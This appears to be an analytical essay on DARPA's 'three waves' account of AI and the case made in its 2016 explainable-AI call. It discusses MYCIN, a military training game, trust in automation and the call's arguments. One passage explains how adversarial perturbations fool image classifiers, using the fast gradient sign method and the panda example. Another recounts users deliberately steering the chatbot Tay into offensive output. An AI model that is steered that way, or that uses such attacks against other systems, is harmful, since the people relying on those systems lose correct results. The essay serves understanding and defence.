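# DARPA's "third wave" of AI and the original case for explainable AI

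## Background: DARPA, rule-based AI and learned models

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI that can give users its reasons, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on XAI in August 2016 and ran a program under that name from 2017 to 2021. In the same period, DARPA officials were describing the history of AI as three waves. The first was rules that experts write by hand, the second was statistical models that computers fit to large amounts of data, and the third, still to come, would be systems that build explanatory models of the world and adapt to context. Whether this account of AI's history led to the XAI program is not obvious, and depends partly on how DARPA chooses what to fund and partly on what people had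 already tried.

### How a DARPA program comes about

The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, partly in reaction to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. DARPA has no laboratories and contracts out nearly all of its research. Its budget was $3.5 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In 2020, companies received 62% of its funding and universities 18%. The agency has about a hundred program managers, who come from universities and industry and stay for three to five years. A quarter of them leave each year, and the agency considers this turnover an advantage.

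A DARPA program manager invents programs and then runs them. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019) describes the process as mostly bottom-up. Directors name broad areas of interest, but the manager proposes the specific program and needs approval from only two people, the office director and the agency director. Officials test the idea against questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for this purpose. The first, as presented in the DARPA video *The Heilmeier Catechism* (Shortridge, 2024), is "What are you trying to do?"

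*Program Management at DARPA* (Jackel, 2019) describes how the agency chose and funded research teams when Jackel ran robotics programs there. Once the director had approved a program, DARPA published a broad agency announcement, or solicitation, which is its public call for research proposals. It received five to ten times as many proposals as the budget could cover. Jackel and a handful of other government employees read and ranked them, perhaps a hundred in total, and the director funded the highest-ranked proposals that the budget could cover. Unlike the National Science Foundation, DARPA did not have university professors review one another's proposals. After that, funding continued only if the teams met their milestones. Several teams with rival methods often work within one program because, Windham explains, the agency wants to find out which method is the most promising.

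A DARPA program manager has to persuade a director that the military needs something, and then persuade researchers that it is worth the considerable work of writing a proposal. The case for a program in DARPA's documents therefore tends to be a story about a user with a problem, which serves as a pitch as well as an analysis.

The XAI program belonged to the Information Innovation Office (I2O), one of DARPA's six technical offices. In a Federal Times interview, *What is the I2O and how does it fit in* (2015), an official said the office concentrates on software and algorithms, with one line of work on the partnership between people and computers. By January 2017 that line of work was called "symbiosis". *DARPA I2O Demystified* (Keromytis, 2017), a set of slides by one of the office's program managers, lists 22 programs under cyber operations, 16 under data analytics and three under symbiosis,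 including Explainable AI. DARPA has since gone back to an older name for the office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026).

### Rules and weights

Suppose a surveillance system has to decide whether to flag a vehicle for an analyst's attention. The vehicle has stood still for 20 minutes, at night, 3 km from the nearest checkpoint. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

A rule-based system applies rules that a person wrote. For example, a rule might flag any vehicle that has stood still for more than 15 minutes at night with no checkpoint within 2 km. When a vehicle meets all these conditions, the computer flags it, and programmers say that the rule has "fired". To explain the flag, the program only has to print the rule. An analyst who thinks 15 minutes is too short can see the threshold and dispute it.

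A learned model starts from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of past cases, each with a label that records whether the vehicle deserved attention, and a training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the labels well. Here is a very small neural network, a common type of learned model. Let x₁ be the time at a standstill in tens of minutes (so 2), let x₂ be 1 at night and 0 by day, and let x₃ be the distance to the checkpoint in kilometres (3). The network first computes two intermediate values:

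h₁ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₃) = 1.4

h₂ = max(0, −0.3x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.4x₃) = 1.5

It then combines them into a score, s = 1.1h₁ + 0.7h₂ − 1.2 = 1.39. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability of 0.80, and the system flags the vehicle.

Every multiplication in the network is visible, but the network contains no sentence that could be printed as an explanation. The value h₁ goes up with time at a standstill and down at night, and nobody chose it to mean anything. A patient person could still work out roughly how this network behaves, because it has only three inputs and nine numbers. That would not be practical for a network with millions of numbers that takes the pixels of an aerial photograph as its inputs.

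People call a learned model opaque, or a black box, when they cannot readily follow its inner calculations, even with full access to them. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA traced the problem to models that machine learning constructs in "their own internal representations". David Gunning, who managed the program, and his co-author David Aha give the example of a picture classifier whose whole output is "This is a cat (p = 0.93)". A user cannot learn from this why the classifier chose that answer or when it is likely to fail.

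Models learned from data vary in opacity, and some are easy to follow. A computer fits a decision tree to examples, but the result is a branching series of tests that a person can read from top to bottom. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha place decision trees at the explainable end of the range and deep learning, which stacks many layers of intermediate values, at the other end.

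### Explanation before deep learning

Researchers were trying to make programs explain themselves long before DARPA described a "third wave" of AI. The best-known early case is MYCIN, an expert system written at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. Expert systems apply rules of thumb from human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints MYCIN's Rule 009 in both code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*.

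Programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English by filling in templates. It also kept an inference trace, a record of which rules it had tried, for what purpose and with what result. When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was applying, the conditions it had already established and the one still to be settled. In this example, the answer would help determine which family the organism belonged to. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule up the chain, which used the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW went down the chain. In one printed session, the user types HOW to see where a fact about the gram stain came from, and the reply is "You said so", followed by the number of the question.

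MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an account by MYCIN's developers, describes how Edward Shortliffe, one of the system's creators, added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code. The group then saw that an English version would be useful to physicians too. The paper also reports a later survey in which 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. The developers argue that doctors have to understand the basis for advice because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it. Decades later, DARPA made much the same argument about analysts and operators. It had also helped to fund the earlier work. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) lists the agency among its sponsors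 on the front page, under its original name, the Advanced Research Projects Agency.

Gunning and Aha discuss these systems only briefly. They write that the explanations "fell short of user needs for comprehension" because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that the systems were also too brittle for the real world. They give no examples, but MYCIN's own developers had supplied many. Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule bars the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. Printing that rule fully accounts for the program's decision but doesn't give the student the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. Other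 explanations would have been true but useless. For example, MYCIN often considered one hypothesis before another because someone had typed in that rule earlier and the program tried its rules in numerical order.

MYCIN's trace accurately recorded its computation in terms a doctor could read, and such a record is hard to get from a large neural network. But MYCIN lacked a model of how drugs and bodies work. In the vocabulary DARPA later adopted, that would be an explanatory model. It differs from a system's account of its own decision, and a program can have either without the other.

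The Army ran into the same gap in a training game. The Army-funded paper *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, in which the player is an infantry captain directing about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. When the player orders a platoon to "clear building", for example, the software assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault the building floor by floor, then splits these tasks further, down to the movements of single soldiers. Players could not always see how the behaviour followed from their orders, and the developers worried that players would blame the software for their own failures.

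Their remedy was a feature they named "Explainable AI", or XAI. The game logged thousands or tens of thousands of events per mission. In the after-action review, the Army's discussion of what happened in an exercise and why, the player could click on one of his soldiers and ask one of five questions, about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers or ammunition. The answers came from sentence templates, much like MYCIN's, and van Lent and colleagues credit MYCIN as a motivation.

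An earlier version also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains' attention on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The game could not answer a question like "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" because its task list contained the sequence of steps but not the reason for it, as in the tetracycline example. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the evaluation did not test the explanations, so no one knew whether they helped.

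DARPA did not invent the term "explainable AI" or start the military's interest in it, and its 2016 call cites the paper on the game Full Spectrum Command. By then, the kind of system that needed explaining had changed. MYCIN and Full Spectrum Command were built on rules and tasks that people could read, but a learned model has no such text to display.

### Trust in automation

MYCIN's developers hoped that explanations would make doctors more willing to accept its conclusions, but acceptance is a poor goal when a conclusion is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two errors in relying on automation. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, uses "misuse" for relying on automation too heavily and failing to monitor it, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and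 See, 2004) gives the cruise ship Royal Majesty as a case of over-reliance and paper mill operators as a case of under-reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army's research laboratory, notes that operators often make both mistakes with automated aids.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance most when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as is normally the case with opaque models.

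Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong, which is different from having a moderate amount of trust in it. Suppose the model that flags vehicles is right in 90% of daytime cases and 60% of night-time cases, while an analyst working alone is right 75% of the time, day or night. Over 100 daytime and 100 night-time cases, the analyst would get 150 right by always following the model or by always ignoring it, and 165 by following it during the day and ignoring it at night.

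The extra 15 come from knowing where the model is weak, and no general increase or decrease in trust would produce them. An explanation is useful if it helps the analyst tell the good cases from the bad. It can also do harm, because a plausible reason for a wrong flag at night would push the analyst to rely too much on the model. Nobody can tell which will happen from the explanation alone. Gunning and Aha accept this and call for experiments that measure how well people do their tasks with the explanations.

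## The three-waves talk of 2016 and 2017

DARPA's leaders presented explainable AI to the public as part of a broader account of what AI could and could not do. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director, gave this account at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016. Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016) reported that she described AI as very powerful but "still quite fundamentally limited". She said DARPA was therefore investing in a third wave, in which machines would explain themselves, tell people their limitations and apply what they had learned in one domain to another. Her talk came three months before the agency's call for explainable AI research, but the timing alone does not show that this account prompted the call.

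Prabhakar gave a fuller version in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of undated slides. The agenda of the National Academies' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a one-day workshop in Washington, lists a talk of that title as her closing keynote on 12 December 2016. John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, then recorded the best-known version, a video. It was out by 22 February 2017, when the Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted DARPA's description of it. Technica Curiosa published Launchbury's own text of the talk, also titled *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. In it he calls the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for computers, a success of "this year". DARPA held the contest's final in August 2016, so he probably drafted the text before the video appeared. The two officials used much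 the same wording and the same examples.

### Four abilities

Both speakers treat intelligence as an ability to process information and divide it into four abilities. On Prabhakar's slides, perceiving means taking in rich, complex and subtle information, learning happens within an environment, abstracting means creating new meanings, and reasoning means planning and deciding. The speakers then rate each wave on each ability, using their own judgement rather than a test.

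| Ability | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Very little | Strong | Strong, in terms of a model of the world |
| Learning | None | Strong, given large training sets | Strong, from few examples |
| Reasoning | Strong, within a narrow domain | Minimal | Strong, using the model |
| Abstracting | None | Nothing new | Some, perhaps |

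Launchbury's examples of first-wave systems include chess programs, logistics software and TurboTax, an American tax-return program. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to each person's tax information. TurboTax can interpret a wage statement but perceives little else, and it does not learn. Launchbury thought first-wave AI was still useful, and he credited its methods with the results of the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs studied computer code and found its vulnerabilities.

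Prabhakar and Launchbury both cite two desert races as evidence for the move from rules to statistics. In 2004 DARPA invited teams to send driverless vehicles along dirt tracks in California and Nevada, a course of 140 miles according to Prabhakar and 150 according to Launchbury. No vehicle finished, and Launchbury says none got further than eight miles. Prabhakar says the vehicles followed their GPS waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. Launchbury gives the example of a black shape in the distance that might be a shadow or a rock. In 2005 five vehicles finished, and both speakers attribute the improvement to software that interpreted the sensor data probabilistically and learned what drivable terrain looked like.

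By 2005 the teams had also worked for another year and learned from the 2004 failure, so comparing the two races does not isolate the effect of machine learning. The diagnosis is still persuasive, because in 2004 navigation already worked and perception did not. It is hard to write a rule that separates shadows from rocks in every light, whereas a vehicle can collect thousands of examples of ground that turned out to be safe.

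Abstracting is the weakest of the four categories because its definition changes from one account to the next. Prabhakar's slides define it as creating new meanings. Launchbury first describes it as taking knowledge from one level and applying it at a higher one, and later as carrying knowledge from one domain into another. *DARPA's latest take on AI illuminates the course of intelligent assistance* (2017), Opus Research's summary of the video for the voice-assistant industry, describes it as adapting to new situations and understanding context, which is close to the definition of the third wave itself. Launchbury was also least confident about this category, saying that a third-wave system "may even start to" use its model to abstract.

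### Stretching and squashing

Launchbury explained second-wave systems using the manifold hypothesis. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so it can be treated as one point in a 10,000-dimensional space. Nearly every point in that space would look like television static. Photographs of one person's face lie close together along a thin curved surface, called a manifold, because a face can vary in only a limited number of ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. Another person's face has its own manifold, and the two may curl around each other.

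Recognising a face then means separating one surface from another. Launchbury represents the surfaces as two intertwined spirals, one red and one blue, on a flat sheet. No straight line can separate them. A neural network applies a series of calculations, each stretching the sheet in some places and squashing it in others, until a straight line can separate the spirals.

A smaller invented case shows how arithmetic can do this. Suppose that a sensor's normal readings lie near 0 and its faulty ones near −3 and +3. No single cut-off separates faulty from normal, because the faults lie on both sides. Now compute two intermediate values, as in the vehicle network described earlier:

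h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

h₁ is zero for every negative reading, and h₂ is zero for every positive one. Their sum folds the line in half at zero, so both kinds of fault land at 3 while normal readings stay near 0. A cut-off at 1.5 now separates them. A deep network repeats this kind of folding many times in many dimensions, and training determines the folds.

Training starts with random weights and finds the folds by making small corrections to them, 50,000 or 100,000 according to Launchbury. He called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids". He also objected to the popular idea that computers simply learn by themselves, since engineers put a great deal of work into building the model and preparing the data.

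The picture shows why such a system can do very well on ordinary cases without having learned the right rule. Training rewards the network for separating the examples it receives, and many different surfaces might do that. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes an experiment in which the data lay on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A person who looked at the points' distances from the center would soon have noticed that there were only two. The essay reports that a network trained on a million points made no errors in 10 million tests, yet its boundary was wrong along most of its axes and in places cut inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

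### The toothbrush, the panda and Tay

Prabhakar's best-known example of a second-wave failure was a photograph of a small child with a toothbrush that a computer had captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat". She said that when such systems are wrong, "they are wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". Launchbury called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

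Her slide credits the captions to Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, and it also includes a correct one, about a construction worker in an orange safety vest. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014) describes how the system worked. One network turned the photograph into a list of numbers. Another wrote the sentence one word at a time, choosing each word based on the previous ones, and received the information from the photograph only at the first word. Karpathy and Li trained the system on pictures with captions written by people. With the settings that gave the better captions, about 60% of its sentences also appeared word for word in the training data.

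A system that learns from common captions will tend to produce common captions, and "holding a baseball bat" is a likely way to finish a sentence about a young boy. This explanation is a guess about this particular picture, but it fits the system's design. Such errors also make appropriate trust harder. A supervisor can often anticipate a colleague's errors by imagining how the task looks to the colleague, but that does not work when the errors come from the statistics of captions. An analyst would also need to know how often such errors occur, and neither speaker gave a rate.

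Prabhakar concluded that AI was suitable for identifying an unfamiliar radar signal and immediately giving friendly aircraft a way to jam it. But she thought a self-driving car relying on sophisticated image understanding might be "imperfect in some dangerous ways".

The panda example is a deliberate attack. Launchbury described an engineer adding a specially designed pattern to a photograph of a panda, after which a vision system that had recognised the panda labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% certainty. The two pictures look the same to a person. The experiment comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, and changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

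Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, the simplest kind of learned model. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by increasing every input that has a positive weight and reducing every input that has a negative one. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.1, and the attacker changes each input by only 0.01. Each change adds 0.001 to the score on average, and together they add

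0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0

If the score was −0.5, it is now +0.5. The formula from the vehicle example now gives a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.38, so the answer flips. The change in the score is the size of the nudge times the average weight times the number of inputs. A photograph can have 150,000 inputs, so with weights of the same size, a nudge of 0.00007 per input would be enough to flip the answer.

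Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If every weight is 0.1 in size and a coin toss decides the direction of each nudge, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The pattern over the panda was harmful because its changes all pushed the score the same way, unlike ordinary grain in a photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended this to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method, which makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, depending on which direction increases the network's error. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a simple linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% without the attack and 99% under it. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The pixels changed by a quarter of the full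 range from black to white, much more than in the panda image, but people can still read the digits easily.

The linear arithmetic only partly explains why the attack method works on deep networks. A network built from max(0, …) operations behaves like a linear classifier as long as none of them switches between zero and a positive value, so the input space divides into many regions with a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an original picture and its attacked version share a region, as the linear explanation assumes. The two were in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

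Launchbury presented the panda as evidence of inherent flaws in second-wave systems and as a reason to move beyond them. The original paper partly supports him. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and compared them to a Potemkin village. But they also reduced the problem with more second-wave training. When they included attacked digits in the training set, the network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it became slightly more accurate on normal ones. It still made its remaining mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4%. The attack also worked on linear models, including some simple enough for a person to inspect every weight, so readable calculations do not protect a system from it.

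Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and, according to Launchbury, had to take it down 24 hours later. Tay kept learning from the people who wrote to it, and it became offensive because many of them deliberately sent it offensive messages. Launchbury observed that Tay was very successful at reflecting what it received. He concluded that engineers have to be cautious about the data that reaches a system that keeps learning.

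He took these cases together as a sign that AI needed a third wave, but they had different causes. The captioning system lacked common sense about toddlers, someone had deliberately fooled the panda classifier, and Tay had learned from bad data. An explanation might have helped a user catch the toothbrush error if it had drawn attention to the part of the picture the system got wrong. It would not have helped with Tay, because the developers could already see where the insults came from.

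### Cats and handwriting

Launchbury's first illustration of the third wave was a picture of a cat, much like Gunning and Aha's. He said a second-wave system's only reason for the label would be that its calculations gave "cat" the highest probability. He would prefer to hear that the animal has ears, paws, fur and other features that lead to the conclusion. Prabhakar's slide lists fur, whiskers and claws, next to an image of a telling feature. A user beside the cat can now say "I understand why/why not" and "I know when it will succeed/fail". The second claim is much harder to justify than the first, because a list of features for one cat gives little idea of which pictures the system will mislabel.

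His other illustration was handwriting. He said that a second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read it well, and that he would soon get bored if he had to show his child how to write something that many times. The comparison is a little unfair, because MNIST's 60,000 training examples cover ten digits, or about 6,000 for each. The gap is still enormous, since a child may need only one or two.

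The alternative he described uses a model of how a hand moves across the page. The developer shows the system how to form each digit. To decide whether a new character is a 4 or a 9, the system compares it with what the movements for each would produce and picks the closer match. Launchbury did not name the research he had in mind, but in 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had published a program of this type, which learned a new character from a single example by inferring the pen strokes that could have drawn it.

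A model like this needs few examples because it already contains most of the knowledge it needs. All handwriting comes from pen strokes, so one example of an unfamiliar character only has to show which strokes were used and in what order. But people built in the knowledge about pen strokes, which makes the program partly a first-wave system. Launchbury expected future systems to learn the structure of the model, and the handwriting example does not show that they could. Handwriting is also an unusually convenient case because the process that produces it is well known. It is far from clear what the equivalent of a pen stroke would be for a photograph of a cat.

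*Third Wave AI?*, a post on Conscious Entities, a blog about the mind, made a similar objection when the video came out. Computers had begun to match people at recognising images, but their failures in odd cases suggested that they worked very differently from people, and nobody knew how people recognise images. The blogger asked where a third wave was supposed to come from if researchers did not understand explainable recognition in humans.

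### Two meanings of "explanatory"

The cat example is about a system explaining its own decision, while the handwriting example is about an explanatory model. Launchbury moved from one to the other with the remark that "we can go further", as if the second were an extension of the first. Prabhakar also joined the two ideas in May 2016, when she promised machines that explain themselves and help people build causal models.

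A system with an explanatory model may still not give a usable account of its decisions. Weather forecasting is an example from outside the talk. The software applies equations for how air, heat and moisture behave, so it models the causes of rain about as well as anyone can. But it predicts rain on Thursday through a huge number of small calculations, and a farmer could not learn from a printout of them why it will rain. Someone has to do the separate work of finding the few factors that mattered and putting them in terms the farmer uses.

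DARPA's Big Mechanism program raises the same issue. It aimed to have computers read research papers on cell biology, extract fragments of cause and effect, assemble them into larger models and predict what would happen if something in the cell changed. Prabhakar's slides include an early result, a web of influences that software generated from 1,000 papers. A biologist could learn about the cell by following the links in such a web, but if an opaque model had read the papers, the biologist might be unable to find out why it took a particular sentence as evidence for a particular link.

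The reverse case is MYCIN, which could print the rule behind its decision on tetracycline but contained nothing about bones or teeth. An explanation that doesn't reflect how the system decided would be worse than either. In the cat example, the fur and whiskers need not have caused the classification. Developers could attach a caption generator like Karpathy and Li's to an opaque classifier and train it on sentences that people write about cats. Its captions would include fur and whiskers because people's captions of cats do, whatever the classifier had relied on. The user would get the answer that Launchbury preferred, but it would be less accurate than the unsatisfactory one about calculations and probabilities, which was true.

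DARPA's own later material sometimes separates explanatory models from explainable AI. Prabhakar's December slides list "Explainable AI" and "Automatic whole-system causal models" as separate third-wave technologies. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, a set of slides from late 2017 or after, gives explanatory models their own diagram, in which the system extracts information from natural sources, explores its models to predict and plan, and develops general principles from what it has learned. Explainable AI comes later, as an answer to users' questions such as "When can I trust you?" But Gunning also labels the first wave "describe", the second "predict" and the third "explain", and "explain" covers both ideas.

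The talk's arguments about abstraction, common sense and learning from few examples are reasons to want explanatory models, but they don't establish the need for an account of each decision. That need comes from users who must decide whether to accept a recommendation, and they would have it even if the recommendation came from a perfect explanatory model. *Third Wave AI?* also noted a drawback of requiring explanations that people can follow. Because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, the requirement might rule out methods that work but are too complicated for anyone to understand, as some computer chess strategies already seemed to be.

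### History or map

The three waves are open to serious objections as a history of AI. Conscious Entities called the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick". The framework groups very different approaches together as rules and leaves out the dead ends and periods of disillusion, so the third wave looks inevitable and the only questions left are when it will arrive and who will build it.

The missing periods include some of DARPA's own decisions. *When the world's at stake*, an article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, recounts how work on neural networks nearly ended after MIT professors proved that the networks of the time could solve only "linearly separable" problems, in which one straight cut divides the classes, unlike in the faulty sensor example above. In Britain, a report by James Lighthill concluded that AI research had achieved very little. DARPA reduced its support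 after years of program failures, and the first "AI winter" began. Expert systems made their remarkable progress later, in the late 1970s. Neural networks, the main technology of the second wave, are therefore older than the expert systems of the first.

Other statistical methods also appeared early. Gunning credits a DARPA speech program with the first use of hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states and estimate the most probable sequence. Prabhakar dates that program to 1971, which falls in the first wave if the waves are periods of time.

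Probabilistic models are the hardest to place among the three waves. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history in a computing magazine, describes how Judea Pearl rebuilt AI on statistical reasoning from the mid-1980s. In his Bayesian networks, an expert can draw a diagram showing, for example, that a flat battery or an empty tank can stop a car from starting. The computer attaches probabilities to the links and reasons from the evidence back to the likely causes. The expert's diagram is handcrafted knowledge, as in the first wave, but the system handles uncertainty well, which first-wave systems are supposed to do badly. Its probabilities can come from data, as in the second wave, but it also reasons, which second-wave systems are supposed to barely do. Because the diagram can represent causes, it resembles the explanatory model that DARPA expected of the third wave.

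DARPA's officials assigned these methods to different waves. Prabhakar's slides list Bayesian networks among the algorithms that made the second wave possible, and the winning software in the 2005 desert race she describes was probabilistic. The handwriting program that fits Launchbury's third-wave example is also probabilistic. Keromytis's briefing of January 2017 lists the office's program on probabilistic programming, which lets people write models of uncertain processes as computer code, alongside Explainable AI under the aim "drive contextual AI technologies". AlphaGo, which Prabhakar classes as second-wave, combined neural networks with the old chess programs' method of searching through possible moves.

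The best defence of the scheme is that DARPA used it mainly to map its research portfolio. Prabhakar's heading was "Three waves of AI technology (so far)", and she wrote that the first wave was still advancing. Launchbury said that the first two would have to be brought together. Gunning sorted DARPA's AI programs since the 1960s by wave on a single chart. *Algorithmic Warfare*, published by the Defense Department information centre DSIAC, quotes DARPA's Peter Highnam as saying "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies". Highnam divided the agency's later AI spending into making second-wave systems more robust, applying them to new problems and exploring the third wave. On this reading, the waves are kinds of work that go on at the same time. Launchbury still found them useful enough to return to in 2023, after large language models had appeared.

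Even if the borders between the waves are vague, the officials' table of abilities is a good way for an agency to notice that it has many programs on perception and few on combining perception with reasoning. The table gives no evidence that the gap can be filled, or that a single kind of system will fill it, and Launchbury admitted that there was "a whole lot of work to be done". DARPA also classed the XAI program with the third wave, which was odd because much of the program's task was to make second-wave models, including deep networks, understandable to the people who had to use them.

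## The August 2016 call for explainable AI

DARPA published DARPA-BAA-16-53, the call that started the XAI program, on 10 August 2016. Most of its roughly 50 pages cover proposal formats, eligibility and contract terms, and the case for explainable AI takes up little more than a page. David Gunning, the program manager, made that case without mentioning waves of AI.

### The argument and its evidence

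DARPA argued that the dramatic success of machine learning would lead to systems that perceive, learn, decide and act on their own. But the models behind this success are hard for people to follow, and a system that cannot explain its decisions will be less effective than it could be. The Department of Defense is particularly interested in the problem because it needs "more intelligent, autonomous, and symbiotic systems". DARPA therefore called for researchers to develop machine learning techniques that produce more explainable models.

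The historical part of this argument has the most support. DARPA wrote that explainability had become a problem partly because AI had succeeded. Early systems left a readable trace of their reasoning, and DARPA cited five works on explaining them. One of these, by two of MYCIN's developers, is only loosely relevant because it is about how the program handled uncertainty. DARPA gave no source for its claim that the early systems were too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world, but few researchers in 2016 would have disputed it.

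DARPA then lists the techniques it considers more effective and more opaque: support vector machines, random forests, probabilistic graphical models, reinforcement learning and deep learning. They are not all opaque for the same reason. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, that vote on the answer. A person can read any one tree but cannot take in all of them together. Probabilistic graphical models include Bayesian networks, whose diagrams an expert can draw by hand. One of the five works DARPA cites on explaining the early, readable systems reviews explanation methods for Bayesian networks, so the same kind of model appears among both the readable systems and the opaque ones.

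The argument depends most on the claim that opacity limits how useful these systems are, and DARPA simply asserts it. The introduction gives no example of an analyst who ignored a good recommendation because it came without reasons, and no estimate of how often this happens. The 20 works in the reference list include neither Parasuraman and Riley's review of misuse and disuse nor Lee and See's paper on trust. The claim is plausible, especially since physicians told MYCIN's developers that they wanted explanations. But people also rely on many things they cannot explain, such as satellite navigation, because those things have worked well before.

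In an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Gunning says that a black box may be fine for many commercial applications, but that some government, military and medical users have to know exactly how the AI approached a decision. The premise is therefore most convincing where errors are serious and a good record is weak evidence about the next case.

DARPA also does not show that the problem is most serious in defence. Its stated reason, that the military needs more autonomous systems, implies only that the military will have many of them. A better reason appears later in the call, where DARPA describes the autonomy tests and observes that operating conditions often differ from those a system was designed for. A military unit that takes a drone to a new region has much less data for judging its decisions than an online shop, which can check its recommendations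 against millions of similar purchases.

The evaluation plan gave DARPA a way to test the claim about opacity. A government evaluator would measure how well people did their tasks with an explainable system and, for comparison, with existing machine learning techniques and a basic user interface. If people did equally well with both, the lack of explanations could not have been holding them back. DARPA also acknowledged that explanations might affect a user's performance "positively or negatively".

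### Six questions from a user

On 11 August, the day after the call came out, Gunning presented the program to researchers who might want to apply. His DARPA slides include a diagram of a user asking an AI system six questions, and a second version in which an explainable system has satisfied the user. The last column below is an interpretation of what each answer would require.

| The user's question | What the user can say afterwards | What an answer requires |
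|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | The factors behind this decision |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | What would have changed the decision |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | Accuracy on different kinds of cases |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | Accuracy on different kinds of cases |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | The system's accuracy compared with the user's own |
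| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | A cause for the error and a way to change the model |

Explaining a single decision helps answer "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", but the questions about success, failure and trust concern the system as a whole. Someone could answer those by testing the model, without looking inside it. For example, a developer can measure the day and night accuracy of the model that flags vehicles, and an analyst who has those figures knows a good deal about when to trust it. Explanations become more valuable when the user faces a situation that the testers did not try, because the reasons for a decision may then be the only clue that something is wrong.

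The last question and its answer do not match, because knowing why a system made an error is different from knowing how to correct it. DARPA treated correction as optional, marking it as "extra credit" in the slides and writing in the call that it would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

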